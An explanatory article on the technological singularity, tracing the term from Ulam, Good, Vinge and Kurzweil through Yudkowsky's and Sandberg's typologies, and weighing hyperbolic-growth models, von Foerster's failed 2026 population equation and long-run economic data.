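# The technological singularity: self-accelerating progress, an unpredictable future and the hope of a controlled transition

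## What do people mean by "the singularity"?

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which self-accelerating technological progress transforms human life so much that earlier models of the world stop working. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam put the idea into print in 1958, and the statistician I. J. Good described its best-known mechanism in 1965. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, named it in the early 1980s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised it in a 2005 book. These four did not mean the same thing. Some writers treat the singularity as a period of very fast change, others as the moment when a mind greater than human appears. Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the world was already in the singularity, but checking that claim requires knowing which meaning he intended.

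A few terms recur throughout the literature. In exponential growth, a quantity grows at a constant percentage rate, so its doubling time stays the same. A quantity that doubles every ten years grows about a thousandfold in a century, and it is finite at every date. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as the quantity gets larger, so doubling times shrink. If the first doubling takes ten years, the second five, the third two and a half and so on, the quantity reaches infinity after twenty years. A superintelligence is a mind that far surpasses the best human minds in practically every intellectual task. Recursive self-improvement is when an AI system improves its own design or builds its successor.

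### The borrowed word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value or goes to infinity. The function 1/x, for example, equals 10 when x is 0.1 and 1,000 when x is 0.001. It has no value at zero, although it is defined on either side. A hyperbolic growth curve has a singularity of this kind at a definite date, while an exponential curve never reaches one, however steep it looks.

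Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, a region of unlimited density that forms when a heavy enough star collapses. *The Singularity* (Brand, 1999) quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking as saying that at this point "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down". The event horizon is the boundary, some distance out from the centre, inside which gravity is too strong for even light to escape. Known physics still holds at the horizon, and a traveller falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special on crossing it. People outside would receive no more news of the traveller after that.

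If the singularity is like the centre, where theory fails, then the rules by which people understand the world stop holding. If it is like the horizon, which limits what an observer can see, those rules may still hold, but nobody on the near side can find out what lies beyond, while those who cross can still see. Brand imagines a society divided in this way, where some people use new technology to cross the horizon and disappear from view, and the rest lag behind and can't follow what the others are doing.

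Writers often confuse the singularity at the centre of a black hole with the horizon around it. ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* places the singularity "at the edge of a black hole", which is where the horizon is. In his first column on the subject, Vinge used the centre as an image of something impenetrable to sight, but that property belongs to the horizon.

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, complains that the mathematical sense of the word has led people to suppose that a technological singularity must involve a real infinity, and to dismiss it as unphysical. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) points out that Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain infinities, which merely mark where the theories stop applying. An infinite value in a model of growth can likewise be read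 as a sign that another kind of growth, or a factor missing from the model, will take over before the date when the model reaches infinity.

### From Ulam to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of "singularity" to describe human history is in an obituary. John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the first electronic computers, died in 1957, and his friend Ulam (1958) wrote about him in *John von Neumann*. Ulam recalls, without quotation marks or a date, a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. These gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

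Later authors have built a great deal on this one sentence. The wording is Ulam's, so nobody can now tell whether he or von Neumann chose "singularity". Ulam is cautious, writing only of an appearance, and the cause he gives is technology in general. He does not mention thinking machines. According to the obituary, von Neumann spent his last working years on a theory of automata and on the nervous system, but Ulam does not connect that work with the conversation. He writes that the present way of life will end, but not that the future will be unknowable.

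"Essential singularity" is also a technical term, which Ulam and von Neumann both knew. It names the most erratic kind of singular point in the theory of complex functions. In any neighbourhood of the point, however small, the function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. It is uncertain whether Ulam intended this meaning, but he did have the theory in mind. On the next page he compares von Neumann's way of forecasting political events from his knowledge of ancient history to "analytic continuation". This standard method extends a function step by step beyond the region where it is first known, but it cannot be carried through a singular point.

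Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) proposed a definite cause for runaway progress. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defined as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design even better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Whether it follows from the premises is a separate question. He thought somebody would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

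The paper's best-known line is that this machine "is the last invention that man need ever make", but Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Sandberg and many others end the quotation just before this condition, which makes the promise seem unconditional. Good's definition and argument do not depend on technology as a whole speeding up, and he does not infer from them that the future becomes impossible to foresee.

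Vinge applied the word "singularity" to the creation of machines more intelligent than people. In a 2001 interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction entry *Singularity*, he recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He then wrote a short column for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*, which his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists as his first attempt at the subject in print. The column predicts that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history will then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". As evidence, Vinge cited the difficulty of writing science fiction about the distant future. An author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough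 for the world to remain intelligible.

Ten years later he gave the full statement in a paper for a symposium that NASA sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, calls the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He names four ways in which minds greater than human might come about:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
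- large networks that "wake up" together with their users
- links between person and computer so close that the user counts as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human brain

Judging mainly from the steady improvement of computer hardware, he wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

In the same paper, Vinge disagrees with von Neumann. He noticed the word "singularity" in Ulam's obituary of von Neumann and concluded that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of "normal progress". For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb. Ulam's text supports this reading of von Neumann. But in the 2001 interview, Vinge credited von Neumann with the view that technology would make the situation unknowable, which is more than Ulam reported.

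Vinge also described how his forecast might fail. If the human brain was a far more powerful computer than most people supposed, or if machines could not think at all, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate increasingly complex design work. The result would look like a golden age, but progress would end.

"Greater than human" intelligence can mean different things. Vinge separates weak superhumanity, which is a mind like a person's running much faster, from strong superhumanity, which is a better kind of mind. He asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would ever arrive at a human insight. Muehlhauser (2012) tries to avoid the comparison with people and measures intelligence by how efficiently an agent steers the world towards what it prefers across many domains, calculated as optimisation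 power divided by the resources used. On that measure, a mind that gets the same results with less computing power is more intelligent. Good's test compares performance with that of the cleverest human and does not count the resources used.

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) returned to a definition closer to Ulam's. In the passage that Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes, the singularity is "a future period during which the pace of technological change will be so rapid", and its effect so deep, that human life changes irreversibly. He expects it to change the concepts people use to give meaning to their lives, from business models to death. Kurzweil's singularity is therefore a period rather than a point, as it was for Vinge. His definition is based on the pace and depth of change and does not mention a superhuman mind, although he did forecast human-level AI for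 2029 and the singularity itself for 2045. On the wording alone, a world transformed by medicine and nanotechnology but without superhuman minds would qualify, though Vinge would have called it a glut of riches.

Academic authors have since defined the word both more broadly and more narrowly. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, define it broadly as "an event or phase that will radically change human civilization", which genetic engineering could bring about as well as AI. The philosopher David Chalmers (2016), in *The Singularity*, mentions a loose sense, in which faster and faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He places the core sense between these, as an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, and *The Singularity: A Reply* treats "singularity" and "intelligence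 explosion" as synonyms. The philosopher David Thorstad, who criticizes the hypothesis that Chalmers defends, treats the explosion as the cause of the singularity and defines the singularity as a fundamental discontinuity in human history, beyond which people's fate depends largely on how they interact with artificial agents.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

This mixture annoyed Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he tried to separate its parts. His essay "Three Major Singularity Schools" (2007), published on the institute's blog, gives each school a core claim and a bolder version he calls the strong claim.

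Accelerating Change is the school of Kurzweil and the futurist John Smart. Its core claim is that human intuition about change is linear, so people expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lives, but advances in technology speed up further advances. On this view, change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and it was faster then than 5,000 years ago. The school's bold claim is that this acceleration follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones. If so, forecasters can give fairly precise dates for new technologies, including AI.

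The Event Horizon school is Vinge's, and its thesis is also called the prediction horizon. Yudkowsky writes that humans have been the smartest beings on the planet for the last hundred thousand years, and that every advance came from a human brain. On this view, technology is about to improve on that brain, so the future will differ from the past in kind, not only in having more impressive gadgets. The bold version holds that nobody can know what a superhuman mind would do without being at least as intelligent, so the future after such minds would be absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. To know where it would move, a person would have to play chess at its level.

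The Intelligence Explosion is the thesis of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. Intelligence has always been the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. For example, people with computer links to their brains would probably use their added intelligence to design better links. The bold claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical, and that the process produces superintelligence before it meets any physical limit. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* later distinguishes cases by whether AI has to improve software alone, software and chip technology, or the production of chips as well.

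The three core claims are compatible and support one another. Accelerating technology brings the means of improving minds sooner, and improved minds accelerate technology further. A world run by such minds would be stranger than a forecast based on the recent past would suggest.

The bold claims are harder to combine. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This forecast contradicts the bold horizon thesis, because it amounts to outguessing a superhuman mind. It also contradicts the bold explosion thesis, because engineers with human brains produced the old rate of progress, and minds that work at the speed of transistors would exceed that rate.

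The horizon and explosion views also conflict, though Yudkowsky does not spell this out. The explosion view predicts that the process will climb rapidly to superintelligence and stop only near physical limits. Nobody could predict this if the future after greater-than-human minds appear were absolutely unpredictable. Believers in an explosion therefore have to weaken the horizon claim, for instance by saying that they can foresee the rise in ability but not what the more able minds will do.

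One can extrapolate a trend to estimate when superhuman intelligence will arrive and still hold that a horizon begins there. Vinge did this when he used hardware trends to arrive at 2005 to 2030. Extrapolating past that point, however, contradicts the horizon. Anyone who gives a date for the singularity and then describes daily life some decades later has given up the bold horizon, whatever terms they use.

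Yudkowsky names Vinge's horizon as the original meaning of the term. That fits the *Omni* column, which describes an impenetrable transition, and Vinge's 1995 remark to *Wired*, archived by Elon University, that he chose the word because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". It only partly fits the 1993 paper, which treats superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity and the failure of existing models as a consequence. That paper also opens with accelerating progress and contains a version of Good's runaway, so all three schools can find their thesis in it.

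### A longer list, and what would count against each entry

Yudkowsky required each school of thought on his list to have premises and a conclusion, and a bare definition has neither. He therefore excluded the Extropian FAQ's proposal that the singularity is the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow. He asked what would make such a moment interesting apart from having a name.

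Sandberg was less strict and included that one among the nine meanings he collected from the literature and labelled A to I. Besides the theses of the three schools, his list contains the emergence of superintelligence, however it comes about, and self-improving technology of any kind. Other meanings come from outside the debate about AI. The priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin expected a shift to a new form of organisation, comparable to the one that turned single cells into bodies. The physicists Didier Sornette and Geoffrey West study systems in which growing interconnection increases both rewards and instability until a crisis forces a change of regime. The list also includes infinite progress in a finite time, though Sandberg comments that few people, if any, find it plausible.

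He adds that each meaning leaves further questions open. The change might begin with one machine or small group, or spread across the whole economy, and it might happen at the speed of computers or at the pace of historical change. Some authors find its suddenness remarkable, while others point to the fact that it happens only once or to the long trend that leads up to it.

Some meanings of "the singularity" imply others, but people often assume links that don't exist. Sandberg shows this with a simple model in which human intelligence stays constant at X, while machine intelligence, Y = a + bt, rises by the same amount b every year. Machines eventually overtake humans, so superintelligence arrives without any acceleration. Evidence against accelerating change is therefore not by itself evidence against superintelligence. Being overtaken could still shock people living through it, because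 they are poor at distinguishing degrees of less-than-human intelligence and would notice the rise only as it neared their own level.

The relevant evidence also depends on the definition. Long historical series of output, population or inventions bear on definitions that describe a process already under way. Sandberg thinks such data can probably neither support nor refute the intelligence explosion or the prediction horizon. Both concern what happens once minds above the human level exist, and the data come from a world without them. The table uses his nine definitions, but the tests in the last column follow from the definitions and are not his.

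| Definition | What must be true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology speeds up its own progress along a regular curve | Growth rates of technology and output that fall for decades, or that jump about with no steady pattern |
| Self-improving technology | Better tools shorten the time needed to develop the next tools | Research that takes as long as before, or longer, although researchers have much better tools |
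| Intelligence explosion | Each gain in intelligence sets off more than one further gain of similar size | AI systems that do most of the work of designing their successors, with smaller gains in each generation |
| Emergence of superintelligence | A mind far above the best human minds is possible, and somebody creates it; no acceleration is needed | Machine abilities that level off at or below the human level despite more computing power and effort |
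| Prediction horizon | Foreseeing what a greater mind will do takes a mind equally great | Detailed forecasts from before the event that prove right after it; nobody can run this test in advance |
| Phase transition | Society, or intelligent life, reorganises itself at a new level | Very powerful technology that existing people and institutions absorb without changing their basic form |
| Complexity disaster | Interconnection raises rewards and instability together until a crisis comes | Systems that keep growing more interconnected while crises become no more frequent or severe |
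| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling, and the singularity is the turn | Acceleration that continues well past the date at which the fitted curve should bend |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field reaches infinity at a finite date | Doubling times that stop shrinking, as those of world population did around 1970 |

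## Can progress feed on itself until growth becomes infinite?

It can in an equation, and whether it does depends on a single number. Let x be the size of something that adds to its own growth, such as a population or an economy. A simple rule for its growth is

dx/dt = k·x^(1+e)

where dx/dt is the yearly gain, k sets the pace, and e measures how strongly size affects the growth rate. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, k·x^e. If e is zero, this rate is the same at every size. If e is positive, the rate rises as x gets larger, and if e is negative, the rate falls.

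### Slowing, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Solving the equation from a starting size x0 gives, for any e except zero,

x(t) = (x0^(−e) − e·k·t)^(−1/e)

If e is positive, the bracket shrinks as time passes and reaches zero at the date

t* = 1/(e·k·x0^e)

The negative power turns this zero into an infinite value of x. Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity. Since k·x0^e is the growth rate at the start, the waiting time is one divided by the product of e and that rate. If e is negative, the bracket gets larger instead, so x keeps growing, but at a falling percentage rate, and it never becomes infinite in finite time. If e is zero, the solution is the ordinary exponential curve.

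The table compares three quantities that all start at size 1 and at first grow by 2% a year (x0 = 1, k = 0.02).

| | Slowing (e = −1) | Exponential (e = 0) | Hyperbolic (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 50 years | 34.7 years | 25 years |
| Second doubling | 100 years | 34.7 years | 12.5 years |
| Third doubling | 200 years | 34.7 years | 6.25 years |
| Size after 49 years | 1.98 | 2.66 | 50 |
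| Size after 50 years | 2 | 2.72 | infinite |

After ten years the three quantities are 1.20, 1.22 and 1.25, so a measurement with an error of a few percent could not distinguish the three kinds of growth. Even weak feedback eventually leads to infinity, though lowering e from 1 to 0.1 delays it from year 50 to year 500.

As Sandberg noted, an infinite value is a sign that the model no longer applies. For example, *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives hyperbolic population growth from a more general equation by assuming that population is still small on the scale of the model. Near the date when the hyperbolic formula gives an infinite population, population is no longer small, so the formula is no longer justified.

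Some researchers still treat the date as informative. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette estimate it at 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and economic indices. They interpret it as "a transition to a qualitatively new behaviour", which may already have begun. On this reading, the equation roughly dates the end of the old pattern but does not show what replaces it.

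An exponential curve has no special date. Popular accounts often mention its "knee", where slow growth seems to turn steep, but its position depends on how someone draws the graph. Take a quantity that doubles every ten years. On a graph from 1900 to 2000, it seems to lie flat until about 1970 and then shoot up. On a graph from 1900 to 1950, the same quantity seems to lie flat until about 1920. The physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that shifting an exponential curve in time leaves its form unchanged, so no moment on it is unique.

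### The population equation that ended in November 2026

The best-known attempt to find a real case of hyperbolic growth appeared in the journal *Science* in 1960. The physicist Heinz von Foerster, with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, argued that people differ from other animals because they communicate and form groups. As IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) explains, they thought this cooperation could push population growth above the ordinary exponential pattern. They fitted their equation to 24 estimates of world population from the past two thousand years. If t is the calendar year and N the number of people, the result, which *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) restates, is

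N = 1.79×10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

In the notation above, e is about 1.01, so the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the number of people. The denominator reaches zero late in 2026. The authors chose Friday 13 November, which Yakovenko describes as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. They wrote that people would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not believe in an infinite population and was using the equation to illustrate a problem.

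The date has now passed. The next table compares the equation with United Nations estimates, rounded to the nearest 0.1 billion.

| Year | Equation | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |

Von Foerster and his colleagues gave their date a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Moving it to 2032 and keeping the other numbers the same still gives about 15 billion people in 2020, nearly twice the real figure.

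For more than thirty years, though, the equation did well, and population was even ahead of it. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms found that population was still ahead in 1994, close to halfway between the equation's publication and its predicted doomsday. IBTimes UK reports that population began to lag behind the equation in about 1993.

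Other researchers date the break differently. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) places it in the 1960s, while Yakovenko finds it only after 2000. Much of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and then fell by half. The equation required about 1.7% in 1968, and more every year after that. Growth therefore dropped below the required rate during the 1970s, but the population was still above the forecast, which took roughly two decades to catch up. By 2020 the equation required growth of 14% a year, while the actual rate was about 1%.

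The fit failed because families had fewer children. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) reports that women worldwide had an average of 4.97 live births in the early 1950s and 2.47 in 2015–20. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that medicine, hygiene and better food supplies had caused the population boom by keeping more children alive. As mortality fell, parents had fewer children, and contraception and the move to cities strengthened the trend. The UN now projects that the population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

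Von Foerster's model of self-accelerating growth depended on a feedback loop in which more people created better living conditions and better conditions led to more people. The second link held for most of history and then reversed. That reversal ended the acceleration, not a shortage of food or space. UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) calls the failed forecast exponential, but an exponential curve could never have produced a doomsday date. The forecast failed because it assumed the growth rate would always rise with population.

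Yakovenko re-estimated the curve in 2025 with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. In his account, population grew exponentially until about 3000 BCE, multiplying by 2.7 every 2,800 years. Growth then sped up slightly, and around 1700 it became hyperbolic and much faster, on a curve that would reach infinity in 2030. Yakovenko attributes this change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* also finds that the 1960 equation describes the first 290 years of the industrial era well, and that population has followed a different pattern for the last six decades.

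Yakovenko goes further and predicts a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030 in place of the infinite value, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. This prediction is much less secure, because the world already had 8.06 billion people in 2023 and, at roughly 70 million more each year, would pass his maximum well before 2030. His hyperbola also fits less well near its end than its description suggests. With his own parameters, the curve without the added peak gives about 8.5 billion people for 2000, far above the real 6.2 billion.

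### Kurzweil's law and his chart of milestones

Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", which he set out in a 2001 essay and developed in *The Singularity Is Near*, covers technology and evolution in general. It holds that each stage produces better methods, which people or nature then use to reach the next stage sooner. Engineers, for example, design new chips on computers that use the previous generation of chips. Kurzweil concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the century's first years.

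Kurzweil's main numerical evidence is the computing power that $1,000 could buy during the twentieth century. On a graph where each step up means a tenfold increase, exponential growth makes a straight line. Kurzweil's line bends upwards, and he calls the growth "double exponential", meaning that the growth rate itself rises exponentially.

A double exponential accelerates without ever reaching infinity. Roodman describes a 1988 economic model by Ronald Lee in which population and technology influence each other's growth this way, and both remain finite at every date. Kurzweil chose 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005, not because his curves become infinite then. Someone could accept his curves and still reject the date, since it depends on what they expect so much computing power to do.

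To show that the acceleration is much older than computers, Kurzweil plotted important events from the beginnings of life to the personal computer. He took them from fifteen lists, including those of encyclopaedias and well-known scientists. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

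Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objected in 2006 that a chart like this would point to "now" whenever someone drew it. If a person remembers one great event from about 1,000 years ago, one from 100, one from 10 and one from last year, the gaps between them are 900, 90 and 9 years, which make a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. Someone in 1900 with the same pattern of memories would have drawn the same line, ending in 1900. People know more about recent events and list more of them, so the line could reflect what they remember as well as how quickly major events occurred.

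Many independent lists reduce the influence of any one person's taste, but all fifteen compilers lived at about the same time and shared the same recent past. A better check would be to collect lists from earlier centuries. If the acceleration were real and led to a fixed date, those older lists should also point to that date, not to the years when they were written.

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster whose collection of milestones Kurzweil had used, objected to the shape of the curve. In his view, Kurzweil had mistaken the early part of an S-curve for an exponential. An S-curve describes growth towards a ceiling:

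dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/M)

Here r is the initial growth rate and M is the ceiling. When x reaches a tenth of M, the growth rate is still 90% of r, a slowdown that would be hard to detect in rough historical data. When x reaches half of M, the rate has fallen by half. Modis also objected to Kurzweil's "knee", because an exponential curve has none.

In 2021 Modis wrote that if milestones had followed an exponential trend, the previous two decades should have produced about five new ones, each as important as nuclear energy, the transistor, the structure of DNA or the internet. He found none. Counting the language models that spread from late 2022 would add one, and a supporter of Kurzweil might add gene editing. Both the test and the chart are equally weakened by their dependence on who counts the milestones.

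Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves, but argues that a new technology takes over when an old one nears its limit. In computing, relays replaced electromechanical calculators, and vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits followed, while the price of computation kept falling. Four such handovers make a fifth plausible, but his law contains no mechanism that guarantees it will happen on time. In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, one participant noted that many small S-curves can add up to one big S-curve as well as to unlimited growth. Others replied that productivity in chips, farming and batteries has risen fairly steadily for decades.

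### Long records of people and output

Economists have looked for acceleration in numbers that depend less on anyone's choice of milestones. Michael Kremer's 1993 study uses estimates of world population going back a million years. His theory starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once. A larger population has more potential inventors, and everyone benefits from each invention. Kremer assumed that for most of history, people used better technology to support more children, so their standard of living stayed about the same. Population should then have grown faster as it got larger.

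Kremer tested this by comparing the population's growth rate between successive estimates with its size at the start of each interval. Roodman reports that, with data up to 1960, Kremer estimated the scale effect, e, at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. Another version gave 1.03. Both are close to von Foerster's value and far from zero. Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the connected landmass of Africa and Eurasia had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by size. This evidence does not depend on the ancient population series, but it covers only a few regions, which differed in much besides size.

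Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) replaces the smooth hyperbola with a series of separate exponential growth modes. Hanson estimates that the world economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, roughly every thousand years once they farmed, and in 15 years or less under industry. Each mode existed long before it grew large enough to dominate the total. Based on the speedup from each mode to the next, Hanson suggested that another might arrive within the next century, with a doubling time of days or weeks.

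This extrapolation rests on only two changes of mode. Roodman points out that it also implies a singularity. If each new era is many times faster than the one before and begins after a similar number of doublings, the eras get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time.

The most careful statistical test is by David Roodman, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a funder of research and charity. He estimated gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. For most early dates, he multiplied population by a low and slowly changing income per person. The series starts at $1.6 billion and ends at $73.6 trillion, in 1990 prices adjusted for differences in purchasing power.

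Roodman added random shocks to the growth equation, so that a plague or a lucky invention affects all later growth in the model. Earlier work had wrongly treated each error as if it had no effect on later growth. He had hoped that randomness would make an infinite outcome merely possible, but the model made it almost certain, with a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that output would never become infinite. His preferred estimate of e was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and the median date for output to become infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

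That last number assumes that the model is right, and Roodman does not believe in infinite output. He also tested the model against its own data, using only the figures from before each date to measure how surprising the next figure would have been. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the model's simulated histories, and all four figures since 1990 were low by the same comparison. The Industrial Revolution therefore looks like a break with earlier history, and recent growth has been slower and steadier than the hyperbolic pattern requires.

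A rough calculation that leaves out the random shocks, with e at 0.55 and infinite output 28 years away, implies that world output should have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. Output had in fact doubled since 2000, an average of about 3.7% a year. With data only up to 2000, Roodman's median date was 2031, so adding nineteen more years of history pushed it back by sixteen. An alternative set of historical estimates, also ending in 2000, gave 2022.

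The finding that e is above zero is less fragile than the date. When Roodman made the ancient figures much larger or smaller, e stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* uses another method and finds that world output from the year 1 to 1973 followed a squared hyperbola, which corresponds to an e of 0.5. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds a stronger effect in similar data, with growth rates rising roughly in line with the size of the economy. But these studies share many historical sources, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

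### How much do the ancient figures prove?

Ben Garfinkel examined those sources in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, published online in 2020. He tested the claim that the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. He found most of the early data very unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Archaeological data that economists had not used before were, if anything, slightly at odds with the hyperbolic pattern.

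Garfinkel does not dispute that growth rose sharply around the Industrial Revolution, but he argues that a single transition from slow to fast growth explains the evidence at least as well as a ten-thousand-year trend. A long trend would suggest that further acceleration is normal and that the steady growth of recent decades is the exception, whereas a single transition gives no particular reason to expect another.

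Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepted in reply that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were too noisy to show a change in growth, since a 50% error in the population estimate for the year 1 would be enough to hide it. But he thought that discarding them hardly favoured either side. They had been one of the main pieces of evidence for continuous acceleration, but also one of the main pieces against it, because growth in that period was slower than the hyperbola predicts.

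Christiano also noted that the hyperbola needs fewer numbers than an account with several separate exponential eras, which needs a growth rate for each era and a date for each change. A model with more adjustable numbers will fit almost any series better, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. He added that growth since 1500, where the data are best, kept accelerating rather than jumping once to a new constant rate. Another participant replied that simplicity should count for less than knowledge of what happened, and that farming and industry look like distinct events with distinct causes.

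Roodman replies that Garfinkel mostly tests whether growth was proportional to the size of the economy, which means an e of 1. Any e above zero implies a date at which output becomes infinite, and Roodman's estimate for output is about 0.5, so rejecting a value of 1 leaves the main question open. Roodman concedes, however, that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and he gives significant weight to the possibility that they are all over.

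A popular version of the argument also depends on the quality of the old data. In the blog post *1960*, Scott Alexander wrote that an ancient Egyptian or Roman economist with modern methods could have plotted the trend and predicted infinite growth around the early twenty-first century. Yakovenko's population curves do not support this. The curve that fits the data up to 1700 reaches infinity in 3130, and the date moves eleven centuries earlier with the arrival of industry. Before 1800, output grew mostly because population grew, so a Roman economist would probably have been wrong by a thousand years or more. *A note on historical economic growth*, a reply to Garfinkel on the blog Cold Takes, calls the past a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with acceleration.

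### Slower growth and more expensive ideas

The record since 1800 is far more reliable, and it shows much less acceleration in the richest countries. In the United States, output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, and the trend has changed very little. The American economy became hundreds of times larger over this period. If its greater size had raised the growth of income per person, as it does in the hyperbolic models, the effect should be obvious.

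Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, thinks innovation has slowed. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he measures the part of growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of labour, education and capital, which economists use as an indicator of innovation. This remainder was about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 and only about a third of that afterwards. Gordon's explanation is that inventions such as electric light, running water and the car changed daily life enormously, but each could do so only once. Travel went from the speed of a horse to that of a jet airliner in little more than a century and has hardly become faster since 1958.

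Growth figures can miss improvements in quality, and Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. Gordon's case against future inventions is therefore weaker than his description of the past. The figures are still a problem for Kurzweil, because computing power grew exponentially throughout the slowdown, and even half a century of rapid progress in one technology did not make the whole economy accelerate. William Nordhaus has since devised economic tests for signs of such an acceleration.

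*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, compares the pace of improvement in several fields with the number of researchers needed to sustain it. The density of computer chips kept doubling every two years or so, as Moore's law describes, but this required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper reports similar declines in research productivity in farming, medicine and the American economy as a whole. Kurzweil's smooth curve for computing thus depended on a rapidly growing research effort, and would have flattened if the number of researchers had stayed the same.

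Technology on its own therefore seems to belong to the slowing case, with an e below zero, but the economy as a whole could still accelerate. A larger economy can pay for more researchers and better equipment, and if these resources grow fast enough, they make up for the rising difficulty of each discovery. Roodman's theoretical model includes this effect: output goes back into technology, machines, education and the support of a larger population, and each raises output in turn. In such a model, steady growth is almost impossible, and the economy tends either to shrink or to accelerate.

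The strength of the effect depends on how much each advance helps or hinders the next, which the model expresses as a number. At zero, a given amount of output spent on research adds the same absolute amount to technology however advanced technology already is, while at negative values it adds less as technology advances. Roodman estimates this number at about −3 from Bloom and co-authors' data for the United States. In his example economy, stagnation remains unstable as long as the number is above −9, so even a steep decline in research productivity leaves enough feedback for explosive growth.

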